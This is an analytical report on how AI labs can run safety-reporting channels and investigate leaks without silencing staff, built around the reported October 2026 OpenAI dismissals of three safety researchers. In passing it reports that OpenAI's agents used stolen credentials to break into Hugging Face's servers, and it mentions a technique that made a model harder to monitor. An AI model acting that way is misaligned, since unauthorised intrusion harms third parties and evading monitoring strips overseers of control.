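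Figures on how the channel performs would be more convincing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave every company it assessed a zero for measuring performance. Anthropic has since committed to monitoring its system, and AIWI says the company had already shared some usage figures informally with METR. A lab could publish how many concerns it received, how long it took to answer them, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them had left within a year.

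The institute also suggests a target for an anonymous survey: at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That is a low bar, because a lab could meet it even if nobody working on the most dangerous models agreed. The lab should look at those teams' results separately if the teams are large enough to keep answers anonymous. An auditor could also test the channel by submitting a realistic but invented concern, without warning the people who run it, and timing the response.

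## Investigating a leak without silencing staff

Even a lab with good reporting channels will have leaks and want to know who caused them. Staff will learn more about the secrecy rules from how the lab treats the people it suspects than from any written policy. If they can't tell why a colleague lost her job, they may stop having conversations that the rules allow. OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 shows how this can happen, although outsiders still don't know what information was involved.

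### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The case grew partly out of the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had used stolen credentials to enter the site's servers, and brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate. METR worked with Redwood Research and published its report in late August. It had six days of access, which Nolan says critics thought too short. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

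On 1 September, The Information published its article about the technique that made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

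OpenAI's explanation has stayed general. According to Forlini, it first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct and told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

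The three researchers published their letter the next day, and each gave a separate account on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies sharing any. Wang said the reason she was given concerned the executive's email account, which she could still open after asking IT to remove her access.

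| Question | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak and Balesni talk to outside safety groups? | Undisputed | Both say so, and say it was part of their jobs |
| Did Wang open a sensitive email meant for an executive? | Undisputed | She says it was an accident |
| Did the three break clear rules? | Disputed | OpenAI says they did so repeatedly; they say they followed the norms of the time |
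| Did OpenAI dismiss them for speaking out about safety? | Disputed | Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext; OpenAI denies it |
| Who was the source for The Information's article? | Unknown | The three deny that it was any of them |
| What information did they allegedly mishandle, and did this do any harm? | Unknown | OpenAI has given no specifics |

The timing is loosely consistent with retaliation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting, all three had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development. But Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing, so supporting a slower pace can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. However, the three were more prominent than most signatories, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

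### Six steps after a suspected leak

#### Establish what escaped

The lab should first write down exactly what got out, when, to whom, and whether it was still secret. If it starts by looking for a culprit, it will probably settle on someone, whether or not that person leaked a secret.

Suppose 40 people could read a document, and one of them leaked it. The leaker had an 80% chance of opening it on the day before an article about it appeared, and each of the others had a 10% chance. An investigator who used the access log to flag everyone who opened it that day would flag 4.7 people on average, and a flagged person would have only a 17% chance of being the leaker.

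Searching those people's messages may also turn up unrelated offences. If 30% of staff have broken some rule on handling information in the past year, investigators who check all 40 will find about 12 offenders, and 11 or 12 of them will have had nothing to do with the leak. Dismissing one of them might satisfy managers while the leaker carries on. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI found its "pattern of misconduct" this way, but staff could reasonably wonder, because the company hasn't said what was leaked.

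#### Tell accident from intent

An access log can show that Wang opened an email, but not why. Wang says that messages to the executive appeared in her own inbox without a label, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening one by mistake. If that is accurate, she reported her mistake as a lab should want, and punishing her would teach her colleagues to keep quiet about theirs. OpenAI may have other evidence against her that it hasn't published.

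Korbak and Balesni shared information on purpose, so their case depends on whether they knew they were breaking a rule. Korbak and colleagues write that the policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", but OpenAI calls its policies clear. The company could settle much of the disagreement by showing the two men the dated rule it thinks they broke.

#### Check for a protected disclosure

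Before investigators try to identify a source, a lawyer who doesn't report to the managers involved should check whether the law protects the disclosure. Labs are likely to get this wrong by considering only who received the information most recently. An employee who spoke to an outside group may have reported the same problem internally first, and California law can protect that earlier report even if it doesn't protect the later disclosure.

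Judging from public information, the contacts with METR were probably unprotected. Balesni's position is less clear, because he was also discussing model monitoring with board members and executives. He hasn't said that he was reporting illegal conduct.

OpenAI had another reason to be careful. Nolan reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed the company the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Two of the three people dismissed had just investigated such an incident and might be useful witnesses. There is no evidence that the subpoena influenced OpenAI's decision to dismiss them, but a review by an outside lawyer would have helped the company show that it hadn't.

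#### Hear the employee

The person who brought the case should not decide it, and the employee should see the allegation in writing and have a few days to respond. Investigators often skip this last step when they are already sure of the answer, which is when they most need to hear something they haven't thought of.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a post on X in which OpenAI said it had acted after a "thorough investigation". The company has not said publicly whether investigators interviewed the three before it decided to fire them. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out, and that he received nothing in writing. If his account is right, this was the weakest part of OpenAI's conduct. The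 company may have needed to cut off his access at once, but it could have done that by suspending him on full pay while it heard his side.

The researchers could also have protected themselves better. When rules are changing weekly, an employee who deals with outsiders should ask for written confirmation of what she may share. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. That is much better than acting alone, but the person who wants to share a document is not a good judge of what an expert could infer from what remains. Having someone from the security team review the documents as well would have been safer and left a record.

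#### Decide on a response

A lab can make its decisions more predictable by publishing a scale to staff in advance. The one below is a suggestion.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | No penalty for the report |
| Accident, with prompt notice to the lab | No penalty; fix the cause |
| Good-faith sharing under an unclear rule | Clarify the rule, with a warning at most |
| Careless breach of a rule the employee knew | Warning and narrower access; dismissal if it keeps happening |
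| Deliberate leak of a secret that the law doesn't protect | Usually dismissal |
| Theft for money, a rival or a foreign state | Dismissal and a report to the police |

The usual mistake is to base the penalty on how embarrassing the disclosure was. An outside board member should review any dismissal of someone whose job is to find safety problems, because the managers that person criticises have an interest in the result.

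OpenAI gave the same penalty to three people who, by their own accounts, had done different things. It may have had good grounds in each case, but a colleague who knew only what was public would have to conclude that OpenAI considered opening the wrong email as serious as leaking a design.

#### Explain the decision to staff

Managers often say almost nothing at this point, on their lawyers' advice. An employee's privacy, a possible lawsuit and the need to protect the secret limit what they can say, but they can nearly always say which rule was broken and what kind of conduct broke it. A manager might say, "Someone sent an unreleased design to an outside group without the approval our policy requires. You may still discuss test results with that group." The second sentence, about what is still allowed, matters most to the staff who remain.

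OpenAI mainly told its staff which possible reasons it had ruled out. Bot Mutiny reports that the company did not directly answer questions from the news site TechCrunch about which policies the researchers had broken. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns, which it could have done without revealing anything to the public.

The researchers handled their public reply fairly well. Their letter appears to contain no technical secrets, and it asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. But Balesni also wrote that the company had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests, a motive that the public evidence doesn't establish.

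### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. This is plausible, since staff had just seen the company dismiss its own contact for an outside investigation. But the three no longer worked alongside those staff. No published figures show whether OpenAI's employees raised fewer concerns or avoided outside evaluators afterwards. OpenAI could compare how often staff raised concerns and worked with outside evaluators before and after October. An anonymous survey would also help, because logs don't record the concerns people keep to themselves.

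One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, has not come true. METR declined to comment on the case. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its systems from inside. The pilot has protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes, and the rules on both had been unclear in the summer.

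They had also feared that evaluators would get much narrower access, and they seem to have been at least partly right. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but also thought the pilot fell short of the promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Neither account shows that the dismissals caused the narrower access, which OpenAI might have chosen anyway.

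By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published anything more about what the three had done, and no outside body had reported on the case.

### The case for firm discipline

A lab has good reasons to dismiss employees who leak, even those with admirable motives. A single document can contain a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the lab excuses anyone who says she acted out of conscience, any leaker can make the same claim, and investigators can't verify it. A rule based on what the employee did is easier to apply fairly than one based on her motives.

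Leniency toward leakers also harms their honest colleagues. Managers who expect every meeting to appear in the press will hold smaller meetings and share information with fewer people, which leaves employees who have never leaked with fewer people to talk to. Firm treatment of a few leakers may therefore allow everyone else to talk more openly. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it said that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

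The argument applies especially to safety staff. They need to know how the newest models work, and their jobs bring them into contact with outsiders. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, and negotiations like that can easily reveal what each company is building. If safety researchers could share whatever they thought important, a cautious lab would tell them less. A lab that can't control what reaches outside evaluators will also give them less access.

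A lab can't always wait, either. Linwei Ding took material from Google over many months, and a company that suspects something similar has to act before the files leave. A detailed public explanation might also harm the dismissed employee, or confirm to a rival which secret was valuable.

All of this supports strict penalties and a quick suspension of access, but not withholding the allegation from the accused or leaving other staff unsure what the rule is. A lab that wants its penalties to deter leaks needs to avoid both, because penalties can only deter staff who know what is forbidden.

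### What deters rule-breaking, and what provokes it

Suppose an employee has a 20% chance of losing her job if she leaks, and a 1% chance of losing it through a mistaken accusation if she follows the rules. Following the rules then lowers her risk by 19 percentage points. If the rules are so vague that careful employees have a 6% chance of being fired, following them lowers her risk by only 14 points. She can also reduce that 6% by never talking to outside evaluators, even when the lab wants her to. Vague rules therefore weaken the deterrent against leaking and give staff a reason to avoid useful work.

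Research on crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. A 2009 survey of 269 computer users at eight companies, by John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta, found that people who knew more about their employer's security policies, training and monitoring were less inclined to misuse its systems. Unlike in the research on crime, the severity of the expected penalty seemed to matter more than its certainty. The survey used hypothetical scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what people did. Both the crime research and the survey at least support telling staff plainly what the rules and penalties are.

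Monitoring can work when it targets a specific offence. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because staff put more effort into serving customers. The nearest equivalent at a lab would be an alert when somebody downloads an unusual number of files.

General surveillance seems less promising. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues (2021), people who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more on a task than people who were not. The researchers think monitored people feel less responsible for their own behaviour, and they found a weaker effect among people who felt fairly treated. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 samples of workers and found a correlation of 0.09 between electronic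 monitoring and misbehaviour at work. That correlation is tiny, and it may arise partly because employers monitor more closely where they already have a problem, but the data show no sign that monitoring everyone improves behaviour.

A field experiment at a telephone fundraising company, which Nagin and three economists published in 2002, helps reconcile these findings. The company varied how often it appeared to catch employees claiming donations that nobody had pledged. Some employees cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught, but many did not, and those who cheated more tended to have a lower opinion of how the company treated them. A lab probably has both kinds of employee. Monitoring restrains those who would break the rules if they thought they could get away with it, and unfair treatment may lead some of the others to behave the same way.

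Explanations can also limit the damage from an unwelcome decision. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Theft rose at both, but it rose less where managers explained the cut fully and expressed regret. Each condition had only one plant, so other differences between the plants could have contributed to the result.

Fair treatment seems to matter even to people who lose their jobs. Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues (2000) interviewed 996 people who had recently been dismissed or laid off. About 17% of those who felt very unfairly treated had filed a wrongful-termination claim, compared with 1% of those who felt very fairly treated. People with a strong legal case may also be more likely to feel wronged, in which case better treatment alone wouldn't close the whole gap. None of these studies measured leaks, and taking money from a restaurant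 till is very different from leaking a training method.

### Whether leaks fell after earlier dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of advanced AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was not publicly known what the two had allegedly leaked.

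Aschenbrenner later said the case against him concerned a planning document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He said the only secret OpenAI could identify was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public. Like Balesni, he said he had edited the document himself and believed that sharing it was normal. OpenAI disputed many of his claims. If both men are telling the truth, OpenAI went two and a half years without writing a clear rule about such documents.

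Leaks from OpenAI continued. Within about five weeks of the report on Aschenbrenner, Vox had the company's exit agreements, and in July Reuters had an internal document about the Strawberry project.

Meta was more open about its policy when it dismissed about 20 people for leaking in February 2025. It said it expected to dismiss more people and that it regularly reminded staff that leaks were banned, whatever the motive. In August 2025, Reuters nevertheless published details of an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say to users, including children.

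These later leaks show that dismissals didn't silence everyone, but there might have been many more leaks without the dismissals. A fall in leaks would also be hard to interpret, because companies tend to crack down after an unusually bad few months, and the next few months would probably be better even if they did nothing. A lab could learn more by counting both confirmed leaks and concerns raised internally every month for several years. If both numbers dropped after a dismissal, the lab would have reason to suspect that it had also made staff afraid to raise concerns.
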